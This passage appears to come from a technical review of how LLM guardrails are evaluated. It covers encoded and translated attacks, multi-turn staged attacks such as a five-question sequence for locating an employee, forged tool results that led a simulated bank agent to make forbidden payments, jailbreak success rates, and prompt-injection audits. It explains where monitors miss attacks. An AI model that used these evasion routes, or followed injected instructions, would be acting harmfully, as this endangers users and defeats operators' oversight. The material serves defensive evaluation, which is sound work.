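YuFeng-XGuard's F1 of 0.484 on the encoded prompts is far above PolyGuard's 0.046 but barely above the score for flagging everything. Both versions of Google's ShieldGemma scored exactly 0.473, which suggests that they did flag everything. F1 alone can't show whether YuFeng-XGuard correctly interpreted some of the encoded prompts or flagged most of them indiscriminately.

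The ShieldGemma score may also indicate a problem with the labels. If the ShieldGemma models flagged every encoded prompt, only about 31% of those prompts are labelled "unsafe", even though all of them come from a collection of harmful prompts. Three language models labelled the prompts by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode many of them. If so, the benchmark counts a guardrail as wrong when it correctly blocks one of those prompts.

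The lowest scores remain valid despite this. WildGuard's score of zero means it caught none of the encoded prompts that the labelling models recognised as unsafe. PolyGuard caught at most about a tenth of them.

Wu and colleagues also gave each guardrail the main model's reply along with the prompt, but this didn't solve the problem. Encoding the prompt lowered F1 on replies from 0.861 to 0.352 for YuFeng-XGuard and from 0.842 to 0.299 for PolyGuard. Both scores are below the roughly 0.40 that a guardrail would get by flagging every reply.

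### Training on altered text

Developers can add altered examples to a guardrail's training data, but the guardrail may learn only the exact alterations it trained on. Oblakov and colleagues found this with an alteration that imitates typing Russian on the wrong keyboard layout. Their training software handled a few letters differently from their test software, and an early version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of attacks altered this way. After they corrected the mismatch and adjusted the mix of altered examples, the released version missed 12.5%. Other changes between the versions may also have contributed.

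The version just before the release missed only 6.1% of these attacks, but it flagged 35.8% of harmless requests with the same alteration, compared with 26.2% for the released version. Halving the misses again would have meant accepting the extra false alarms. F1 on all the altered requests was almost the same for both versions (0.849 and 0.852).

Oblakov and colleagues then added training data in six more rounds, and reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other. One round aimed at false alarms cut them from 26.2% to 22.2% on the keyboard alteration and from 61% to 20% on a public set of hard benign prompts. But misses on altered attacks rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so the developers rejected the change, though an operator with mostly harmless traffic might have accepted it.

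All these versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether a larger model would avoid the trade-off. However, a 32-billion-parameter model that the developers considered using to label training data flagged 82.7% of harmless texts with the keyboard alteration, compared with 25.3% for their small model.

The released guardrail missed 4.1% of unaltered attacks and between 4.6% and 13.6% of attacks under seven of the eight alterations. Under the eighth, an informal rewrite that its training hadn't included, it missed 30.7%. Its training hadn't included text entirely in lower case either, but it missed only 4.6% of those attacks. Changing the wording seems to have caused more misses here than changing the characters. Under the coding definitions, informal wording alone doesn't count as obfuscation.

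These results come from the developers' own Russian test set, which they used while choosing between versions. Performance on new text could be worse.

### Restoring the text first

An alternative is to undo the alteration before the guardrail processes the text. Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard adds a restoration step to Llama Guard 3 8B. The step checks for one standard computer encoding, one language (Zulu) and one family of simple ciphers, and converts any text it recognises into ordinary English. They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 attack prompts.

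They created their attacks by applying ten methods to 1,879 harmful prompts. The table gives the share that each guardrail blocked.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 8B | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Simple cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Translation into Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| All ten methods | 57.5% | 94.05% |

Seven of the ten methods behind the headline figure of 94.05% are other kinds of attack, such as fictional framing and fixed jailbreak templates, so the figure doesn't measure performance on obfuscation alone. The same ten methods also appear in the fine-tuning data, which makes the figure weak evidence of performance on new kinds of attack.

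Yang and colleagues report a combined score, √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)), instead of a separate false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − score² / recall. For DecipherGuard, that is 1 − 0.9644² / 0.9405, or about 1.1%. The same calculation gives an estimate for each version.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.7% | 0.1% |
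| With restoration | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

This means about 22 false alarms for DecipherGuard and two or three for Llama Guard on the 2,000 harmless prompts in the test. By these figures, DecipherGuard appears to increase false alarms, although Yang and colleagues write that their method reduces them. The combined score improved because recall rose so much. Most of the extra false alarms came with fine-tuning, and restoration alone added almost none.

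However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from a public dataset, so they provide little evidence about harmless text in Zulu or in code. A programmer who pastes encoded data into a chat could trigger false alarms more often than these prompts did.

Restoration works only if the software can recognise the form of disguise and reverse it. DecipherGuard can reverse three forms, and any other disguised text reaches the classifier unchanged. Developers can add more decoders, but each has to match the attacker's method closely, much as the training and test alterations had to match in the Russian guardrail. Running more decoders also takes time. DecipherGuard's restoration step adds about 38 milliseconds to a typical check of 333 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the cipher search.

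A decoder can also make mistakes. It may turn a harmless product code into nonsense, or a translation may lose the detail that made a request harmful. One precaution is to run the classifier on both the original and the restored text and block the message if either is flagged. This protects against a bad restoration but gives each harmless message two chances to be wrongly flagged.

### Language as a false cue

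Training data can cause a guardrail to treat an unfamiliar language as obfuscation, and the guardrail will then block many people who are simply writing in their own language.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a guardrail trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones. In an early design, the developers added translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

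For the final version, the developers pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and translate both into 46 languages. They also apply encodings and other alterations to both kinds of text, so that the alteration itself does not predict the label.

The argument is persuasive and the weather example shows the problem clearly, but the overall results don't show how much the solution helped. HaloGuard's two models had average F1 scores of 0.909 and 0.920 over seven benchmarks, but those averages reflect many changes to the training data at once. A direct test would compare two versions of the guardrail that differ only in whether the harmless prompts are translated. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was also trained on altered text of both kinds, and it still flagged 26.2% of harmless requests with the keyboard alteration, so balanced examples may reduce a false cue without removing it.

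Writing an attack in another language doesn't always make it harder to catch. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 guardrails on English and Russian versions of the same 4,417 injection attacks, and ten caught a larger share in Russian. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian, while Llama Guard 4 caught 66% in English and 53% in Russian. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% in Russian, but at least 27% of the Russian set overlaps with its training data.

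The injection set contains no harmless text, so higher recall in Russian could come from flagging Russian indiscriminately. That is unlikely for Qwen3Guard 8B, which flagged only 3% of the unaltered harmless Russian requests in the separate test above. In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guardrails had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but F1 also depends on the share of unsafe prompts in each language, so this doesn't show that Chinese attacks were easier to detect.

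An evaluator who translates attacks for a test also needs to check the translations. HaloGuard's developers found that a model asked to translate a harmful prompt had refused in Swahili, and their English refusal filter didn't detect it. If a refusal like that enters a test set as an attack, the guardrail will correctly pass it, but the evaluator will record a miss.

### Finding out whether the disguise caused the miss

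The three-version test for roleplay also works here, with the disguise in place of the story. If the guardrail also misses the plain version of the attack, a decoder won't help. If it flags a harmless request in the same disguise, training it on more altered attacks could cause more false alarms.

For an attack in another language, a fluent speaker should write or check all three versions, and the evaluator should report recall and false alarms separately for that language.

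## Multi-turn staging

Suppose a user asks a company's assistant five questions about an employee: which office she works in, when her shift ends, what car she drives, where staff park, and whether the car park has cameras. A colleague or visitor might ask any one of these, but a stranger with all five answers would know where and when to find her alone.

A guardrail that scores each message separately evaluates the question about cameras without the first four messages. It therefore has to give the question the same score whether it comes from this user or from someone worried about leaving a bicycle there. The same problem affects sequences of tool calls, and benchmarks create it artificially when they use fragments cut from longer conversations.

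*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of risk by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every message scores below the threshold for single messages, and a score that uses the history exceeds its own threshold. Whether a conversation meets this definition depends on the guardrail, because a better classifier might flag one of the five questions. The coding definition used here depends only on the text.

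### Four ways to score a conversation

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the five questions scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. It passes them all. The table compares this attack with two harmless chats. The first has 40 messages about a holiday, of which 38 score 0.05 and two, far apart, score 0.3. In the second, a nurse asks 20 questions about drug doses, and each scores 0.3.

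| Method | Alarm at | Five-message attack | Holiday chat | Nurse's chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest message score | 0.5 | 0.4, passes | 0.3, passes | 0.3, passes |
| Running sum | 1.5 | 1.6, flagged | 2.5, flagged | 6.0, flagged |
| Running sum, less 0.1 per message and never below zero | 0.7 | 1.1, flagged | 0.2 at its peak, passes | 4.0, flagged |
| One score for the whole conversation | 0.5 | 0.9, flagged | 0.05, passes | 0.1, passes |

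Using only the highest message score misses the attack. Summing the scores catches it at the fifth message, but would also flag any chat that went on long enough. Subtracting a baseline, the typical score of a harmless message, from each message's score keeps the holiday chat from being flagged and catches the attack one message earlier. This method still flags the nurse, whose questions all score above the baseline.

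The last row assumes a detector that processes all the messages together and identifies how they relate, so it isn't calculated from the message scores. This is the only method here that could distinguish the nurse from the attacker, but it has to process more text each time, and real detectors of this kind make mistakes.

Averaging message scores doesn't help either because, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, a weighted average can never exceed the highest score, however long the attack lasts. He proposes an alternative for filters that match text patterns, where running a language model is impractical. The formula starts with the highest message score, adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, and adds 0.15 for each additional category of pattern. It also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and repeated requests.

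With the filter's threshold of 0.7, four messages that each score 0.5 in one category reach 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the conversation. If only one of four messages is suspicious and it scores 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.41, and the conversation passes. Because the formula uses the share of suspicious messages instead of their number, a chat doesn't score higher just because it is long. However, harmless messages also lower the share in an attack. Of the filter's 54 misses, 15 were attacks that began with harmless messages.

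The filter caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from jailbreak sentences that fell into the filter's own pattern categories, which favored the filter. He writes that he tuned the formula on separate data, but his tuning chart lists the same numbers of conversations as the final test and gives the same recall.

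The filter caught nothing in two other collections, where attackers used innocuous wording throughout. It adds up the scores of individual messages, so a conversation in which every message scores zero also totals zero.

### Warning before the model complies

A guardrail also has to catch a staged attack before the model gives a harmful reply. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the detection lead, the turn of the model's first harmful reply minus the turn of the detector's first alarm. A reply counted as harmful only if at least two of three classifiers labelled it harmful. The lead is positive if the alarm came at least one turn before the harmful reply and negative if it came after.

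The SafeDream paper compared its detector with five guardrails that judge each turn independently, using three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks and harmless conversations on matching topics.

| Detector | Lead, XGuard-Train | Lead, SafeDialBench | Lead, SafeMTData | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | −0.53 | −0.89 | −0.68 | 17.7–22.4% |
| R2-Guard | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.41 | 13.7–18.8% |
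| BingoGuard | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.36 | 13.2–17.8% |
| GuardReasoner | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.39 | 13.7–14.7% |
| SelfDefend | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.35 | 11.5–23.8% |
| SafeDream | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 6.6–8.0% |

On average, all five guardrails reacted only after harmful content had appeared, but they weren't late in every conversation. The lead in each conversation is a whole number, so an average between −1 and 0 means that some leads were zero or higher. An alarm at a lead of zero is in time because the detector checks the user's message before the model replies. Lower thresholds would produce earlier alarms, but these guardrails already raised more false alarms than SafeDream did.

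SafeDream reads the activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B and converts them into a risk score for each turn. It then adds the scores up much as the third row of the worked example does, using a method called CUSUM:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + Λ(t) − κ)

G(t) is the running total after turn t, Λ(t) is the log-odds of the risk score, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. When the total is close to the alarm level, SafeDream simulates three more turns with typical attack messages and three with harmless ones. If the simulated totals differ enough, SafeDream raises the alarm early. Yan and colleagues found that this simulation accounts for most of the early warning, while CUSUM limits false alarms.

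SafeDream reached an AUROC of 0.915 on SafeMTData, one of the collections where Corll's filter caught nothing. Activations can evidently contain signs of an attack that a text-pattern filter misses. But SafeDream, like any probe, needs access to activations. Yan and colleagues also trained and tested it by cross-validation within each collection, the method that inflated the scores of Fomin's probes, so its lead may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

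### A threshold that flagged every harmless chat

Mishra and colleagues built their detectors on three signals that don't require access to activations: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information the model has revealed about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often. Their simplest detector takes a weighted sum of the three.

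The researchers first set the detector's threshold on CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 gradual attacks in it have three user messages, and all 1,050 other conversations have one, so a program that counted messages would separate the two groups perfectly. A conversation with one message can hardly drift, so no conversation in the second group scored above 0.018. The threshold for catching 90% of the attacks was also about 0.018. At that threshold, the detector flagged all 120 harmless chats they tested from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had made public.

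They then built their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, which pairs every attack with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, each with eight user messages. A second version has more varied wording. The researchers reset each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks, then ran the detectors on 1,000 ShareGPT chats. CRA-Net is a small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn, and CRA-Net DA is a version trained to ignore differences between kinds of attack.

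| Detector | Harmless chats flagged, threshold from version 1 | Harmless chats flagged, threshold from version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 0% |
| CRA-Net | 11.6% in the text, 0% in the table | 20.0% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0% in the text, 60.0% in the table | 0% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for two of the six rates. For CRA-Net DA, the 60% figure is more likely to be right because, according to a note, the threshold fell where the scores of harmless chats cluster.

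The weighted-sum detector flagged 0% of ordinary chats, but on the first version of CRA-Bench it flagged two thirds of the harmless twins. It could not tell an attack from a harmless conversation on the same subject. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole transcript, separated the attacks from their twins perfectly.

The recalibrated thresholds were also fragile. After the researchers added two more kinds of attack, the threshold that caught 90% of them with CRA-Net DA was 0.476, and it flagged every ShareGPT chat. They then chose a threshold by limiting false alarms on the chats instead. This raised it by 0.016, to 0.492, where CRA-Net DA flagged none of the chats and caught every attack in the test. The false-positive rate could be higher on new chats, because the researchers used these same chats to choose the threshold.

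Their last test used 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, each with three user messages. The two existing guardrails received full transcripts.

| Detector | AUROC on generated attacks | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.996 | 0.695 |

Llama Guard received the whole conversation in both tests, so missing history can't explain its drop. CRA-Net DA, trained only on generated attacks, had an AUROC of 0.929 on the human-written ones. Plain CRA-Net also ranked the conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919, but it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with 1.8% false alarms, because its threshold was set on generated attacks and didn't suit the human-written ones.

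### Confusing the category without missing the harm

A long conversation can reduce a classifier's accuracy without making it miss more attacks. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) started with 466 unsafe questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot. A language model played the patient and sent three follow-up messages designed to get a harmful answer, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training.

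The researchers prompted GPT-4.1-mini to assign each turn to one of five kinds of harm or to "benign". The model also received all the earlier turns.

| Classifier's answer | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The right kind of harm | 95.5% | 48.5% |
| The wrong kind of harm | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Benign, which is a miss | about 1% | about 1.5% |

The last row is what remains after the other two. Misses stayed between 1% and 7% over the four turns. In two thirds of the confusions, the classifier chose "unlicensed practice", which includes questions about prescriptions, because the follow-ups increasingly resembled such questions.

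A guardrail that only has to block harmful messages would therefore have been almost as effective at turn 4 as in earlier turns. Sheoran and Hao used the classifier to add a warning to each flagged message before passing it to the chatbot. Unsafe replies at turn 4 fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, even though about half of the warnings must have named the wrong kind of harm.

The classifier with the low miss rate also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. The researchers tested harmless prompts only as single messages, so the false-alarm rate after four turns is unknown. The fall in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks, because in a separate test of 464 of the opening questions, the classifier named the right kind of harm for about 88%, rather than 95.5%.

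Most of these conversations are not multi-turn staging as defined here, because the first message already contains the unsafe question. They test whether a classifier keeps recognising the request as unsafe while the user argues for it. A staged attack is harder to detect because its opening messages contain no unsafe request.

### One technique behind a hundredfold rise

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested the effect of conversation history by replaying each of 4,371 attacks on 14 models, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full sequence. People had written the attacks for a public contest in which they tried to get a simulated bank's AI agent to send money to forbidden recipients.

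This table counts forbidden payments at the three policy levels that allowed only some recipients. No guardrail was running, so these are model failures, not guardrail misses.

| Attack family | Last message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection, which imitates structured data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
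| Six other families combined | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

The large rise comes almost entirely from forged tool results that marked the recipient as verified. These appeared in the attacker's messages in 103 attempts, from just eight contest sessions. Those attempts led to 111 forbidden payments with the full sequence and one with only the last message.

Part of that gap may come from the replay method. Uchibeke lists 532 runs that replayed only the last message of these attempts, which is exactly 38 attempts on each of 14 models. In the other 65 attempts, the forgery seems to have been in an earlier message, which the shorter replay left out. A guardrail might also catch the forgery in the one message that contains it. If so, the attack needs several messages to persuade the model but not to get past the guardrail, and it wouldn't count as multi-turn staging.

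A fixed check that compared each recipient with the approved list stopped every forbidden payment in these attempts. Uchibeke's company makes the check, but the result isn't surprising, since a forged message can't change the list.

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found much larger differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They tested 15 closed models without the content filters that products may add. Depending on the model, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks 7.89% to 88.30%. The change varied between models, as these six examples show.

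| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of these were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, and the other three, the Amazon models, were less vulnerable. Unlike in APort Vault, no single technique dominated. On average across the models, each of the five multi-turn strategies succeeded 20% to 30% of the time.

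The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Uchibeke replayed fixed messages that people had written for a different conversation, while Cisco's attacker could respond to each model's replies. Sheoran and Hao's results suggest that this difference matters. By turn 4, fixed follow-ups produced unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini 58.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for an attacker free to change tactics. APort Vault therefore probably understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

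Cisco's comparison has a different weakness, because Conley and Chang used 2,006 fixed prompts per model for the single-turn test and a separate set of adaptive attacks for the multi-turn test. The different prompts could account for some of the gap, including the apparent improvement of the Amazon models. But conversation history can also help a model resist attacks. In Sheoran and Hao's tests, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies that were unsafe fell from 31.8% at turn 1 to 4.1% at turn 4 against the same attacker, and its replies mentioned the manipulation increasingly often.

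Neither study can supply a guardrail's miss rate, but Cisco's figures give a rough idea of how often a missed attack would work on each model.

### Checking how much history the guardrail received

An analyst who finds a missed staged attack should first check what the guardrail received at each turn. If the application sent only the newest message, retraining the guardrail won't help. If the application sent the whole conversation, the guardrail may still have read only part of it. Prompt Guard, for example, has a 512-token limit, so a longer conversation has to be split, and the parts of an attack may end up in different segments. The miss points to a weakness in the classifier only if the guardrail read the whole conversation at once.

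The log should include the score after each message, the turn of the first alarm and the turn of the first harmful reply. Most benchmarks count an attack as caught if the guardrail flags it at turn 6, even if the model had already given the harmful answer at turn 4.

Harmless conversations in the test need to be as long as the attacks, and some should stay on sensitive subjects throughout, as the nurse's does. Otherwise the evaluator may repeat the CoSafe mistake and choose a threshold that mainly flags long conversations.

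## Reading an average through the categories

Once coders have labelled the attacks that a guardrail caught as well as those it missed, an evaluator can compute recall for each category and use it to explain the pooled score. If every attack has exactly one label, this identity links the two:

pooled recall = Σ (category's share of attacks × category recall)

Suppose a test has 80 direct attacks and 20 indirect ones. The guardrail catches 76 of the direct attacks (95%) and 8 of the indirect ones (40%), or 84 out of 100. A pooled score like this is an average of the category recalls, weighted by each category's share of the test: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. Whoever assembled the test chose those weights by deciding how many attacks of each kind to include.

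### How a different mixture reverses a ranking

Call that guardrail A and compare it with guardrail B, which catches 75% of both kinds of attack.

| Mixture of attacks | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% direct, 20% indirect | 84% | 75% |
| 20% direct, 80% indirect | 51% | 75% |

A has higher recall than B on one test and lower recall on the other, although neither guardrail has changed. If d is the share of direct attacks, A's pooled recall is 0.40 + 0.55d, which reaches 75% when d is about 0.64. At equal false-positive rates, A catches more attacks if at least 64% of them are direct, and B catches more otherwise. Operators rarely know their exact mix of attacks, because missed attacks leave so little trace, but they may know whether the direct share is above or below 64%. For example, a chatbot that reads no outside documents receives hardly any indirect attacks.

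A change in mixture can also hide an improvement. Suppose an update lowers A's recall on direct attacks from 95% to 90% and raises its recall on indirect attacks from 40% to 60%. Meanwhile, the share of indirect attacks in the operator's monthly test grows from 20% to 50%. The pooled score falls from 84% to 75%, but the old version would have scored only 67.5% on the new mixture, so the update helped. To compare two versions fairly, the evaluator has to use the same shares for both.

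Oblakov and colleagues, who developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro, saw a smaller effect of this kind when they removed one category from the attack set S-Eval because it overlapped with their training data. The guardrail's recall on that category was 0.996, and removing it lowered pooled recall from 0.806 to 0.784. By the identity, the category must have made up about a tenth of the attacks.

Some tests depend almost entirely on one source. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), for example, took 86% of its attacks from a single dataset, so its pooled recall mostly reflects recall on that dataset.

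### Share of misses and miss rate

A category's miss rate is the share of its own attacks that the guardrail misses. Its share of misses is the fraction of all misses that belong to it, which also depends on how many attacks of that kind the test contains:

share of misses = category's share of attacks × category miss rate / pooled miss rate

An audit of a guardrail for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how much the two can differ. MCP is a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

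Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş (2026) reviewed the individual decisions of their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They tested a rule engine with 93 text patterns (configuration C1) and a pipeline that combines a different set of rules with a comparison against 565 reference texts (configuration C2). Of the 3,479 attacks in the test, 2,676 are labelled indirect and 717 direct. The other 86 belong to 29 smaller types.

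| Type | Attacks | Missed by C1 | C1 miss rate | Share of C1 misses | Missed by C2 | C2 miss rate | Share of C2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 2,676 | 874 | 32.7% | 64.5% | 77 | 2.9% | 42.3% |
| Direct | 717 | 437 | 60.9% | 32.3% | 93 | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Other | 86 | 44 | 51.2% | 3.2% | 12 | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| All | 3,479 | 1,355 | 38.9% | 100% | 182 | 5.2% | 100% |

C1 missed direct attacks at almost twice the rate of indirect ones. Indirect attacks still account for nearly two thirds of its misses because the test contains 3.7 times as many of them. A team that counted only the misses would wrongly conclude that indirect attacks were C1's weak point.

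Direct attacks make up the larger share of misses in C2, even though their miss rate fell from 61% to 13%. Their share grew because C2 eliminated 91% of the indirect misses but only 79% of the direct ones. A growing share of misses is therefore not evidence that a guardrail has become worse at catching that kind of attack.

The same arithmetic explains the gain in pooled recall, which rose by 33.7 percentage points from C1 to C2. Indirect attacks contributed 22.9 points, direct attacks 9.9 and the other types 0.9. Recall rose more on direct attacks (48 points) than on indirect attacks (30 points), but direct attacks were only a fifth of the test.

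### Does an escalation count as a catch?

C2 can allow an input, block it or escalate it to a person. Computing recall requires reducing these three outcomes to two. The flag convention, as Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş call it, counts an input as detected if the system blocks or escalates it. The denial-only convention counts only blocked inputs. C1 never escalates, so its figures are the same either way. The third configuration, C3, adds a language model that reviews some of the escalated inputs.

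| Configuration | Recall, flag | False-positive rate, flag | Recall, denial-only | False-positive rate, denial-only | Inputs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, rule engine | 61.1% | 6.0% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| C2, pipeline | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| C3, pipeline with model reviewer | 94.8% | 11.7% | 42.3% | 4.7% | 38.6% |

C2 blocked only 28 of the 3,479 attacks on its own. Its 94.8% recall and all the category figures above use the flag convention. These figures suit an operator whose staff review every escalated input before it goes further and make no mistakes. If the application lets escalated inputs through before review, the denial-only figures are more accurate.

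C2 and C3 have the same recall and false-positive rates under the flag convention, although C3 blocked 1,492 more inputs. The model reviewer judged 90 of the escalated inputs harmless, but the system's rules didn't allow it to release them.

The 68.5% escalation rate is an average that depends on the mix of inputs, and 70% of the test inputs were attacks. C2 escalated 94% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless inputs. If those rates held and only 1% of real traffic were attacks, about 11% of inputs would go to a person, which is still a lot of work.

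### When a category stands for something else

The low miss rate for indirect attacks may come mostly from how the test inputs were built, rather than from the attacks being indirect. CASCADE's developers built 3,281 of the 5,000 test inputs by putting an existing text inside one of five fixed wrappers, most of which imitate a tool's output. Four wrappers hold only attacks, and each includes a suspicious phrase of its own, while the fifth holds only harmless texts. A rule that checks only for the opening words of the four attack wrappers would catch 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms, whereas C1 caught 61.1%.

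Most of the original texts are also in the test, so the audit could compare the same attack with and without its wrapper. C2 flagged 86.0% of the attacks without a wrapper and 98.0% with one. C1 flagged 42.6% without and 67.6% with.

At least 1,731 of the 2,676 indirect attacks (65%) must be in wrappers, because 2,534 attacks are in wrappers and only 803 attacks have a type other than "indirect". The audit doesn't report the exact number. Anyone who used the miss rates to conclude that C2 handles planted instructions well would be relying partly on how it responds to four stock phrases. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, C2's recall was 85.8% and its false-positive rate was 21.1%.

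A pooled score can also hide the effect of familiar test data. C2 compares inputs with its reference texts, and 609 of the test inputs match one of them. Among attacks without a wrapper, C2 caught 92.4% of those that matched a reference text and 83.2% of those that didn't. Yet removing all the matches barely changed pooled recall, which went from 94.8% to 94.9%. Nine in ten matches have no wrapper, and C2's recall is lowest on that group. Removing them lowered recall by taking out familiar texts but raised it by leaving fewer attacks from the hardest group, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

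All these figures are probably too favourable to CASCADE because its developers used the same collection to build the system and set its thresholds.

### How little a small category proves

Nine of the audit's smaller types contain five attacks each, and C2 caught all five in every one. A recall of 100% looks conclusive, but five attacks can't rule out a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

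m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 5, the bound is 45%. A guardrail that misses 45% of such attacks would still catch all five in about one test in 20.

| Attacks tested, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss out of five raises the bound to 66%. C2 caught four out of five attacks in two of the audit's other types, but that doesn't establish that it is worse at these types than at the nine with perfect scores. Fifteen more types contain one attack each, so recall on each can only be 0% or 100%.

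The evaluator can combine types that have few attacks to get a more precise average. C2 caught 53 of the 55 attacks in the 11 types with five each, so the upper bound on the group's miss rate is 11%. The combined figure doesn't show whether C2 does much worse on one type than on the rest, so combining types makes sense only if they are similar enough for their misses to share a cause and a remedy.

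These bounds assume that the attacks are independent. Five rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than five separate attacks, because a guardrail that catches one will probably catch the others. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş grouped each text with its duplicates and wrapped copies and found that their 5,000 inputs contain at most 1,286 independent ones.

### Recall for each family at one false-positive rate

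An evaluator should use the same threshold for every category, because a deployed guardrail has to score an input before anyone knows its category.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 12 families of jailbreak and four open models. It tested four detectors that use a model's internals, along with a check for text to which a language model assigns low probability. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts.

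They first set the thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of harmless prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. On harmless prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. They then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, which lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. This table gives some of MTK's results at the new thresholds. The SAA attacks add a suffix to a harmful request.

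| Attack family | AUROC, Llama-3 | Recall, Llama-3 | AUROC, Mistral | Recall, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | 0.975 | 75.2% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.984 | 95.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| TAP | 0.975 | 92.0% | 0.955 | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts, although its AUROC was 0.918. That AUROC means an SAA prompt scores higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time. To be caught at a 5% false-positive rate, the prompt has to score higher than about 95% of harmless ones. If every SAA prompt scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the rest, the AUROC would be 0.92 and recall would be zero.

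A small change in the threshold can therefore change recall greatly. On Llama-2, MTK's recall on SAA went from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who can tolerate the extra false alarms would catch all the SAA attacks.

Many operators need fewer false alarms. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, MTK's mean recall on Llama-3 fell from 74.2% to 17.4%, and its recall on SAA with Mistral fell from 100% to 0.2%. The highest mean recall for any detector that reads the model's internals was 41.6%. The check for improbable text still caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, but its mean recall over all 12 families on those models was 12% to 17%.

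The mean gives each family the same weight, including one with 19 prompts. For MTK on Llama-2, mean recall at the 5% target is 57%, but weighting each family by its number of prompts gives about 51%. Neither average predicts recall on an operator's traffic unless the families appear there in the same proportions as in that average. The results for each family also show more clearly where the misses come from. On Llama-3, SAA accounted for 13% of the prompts and about 53% of MTK's misses.

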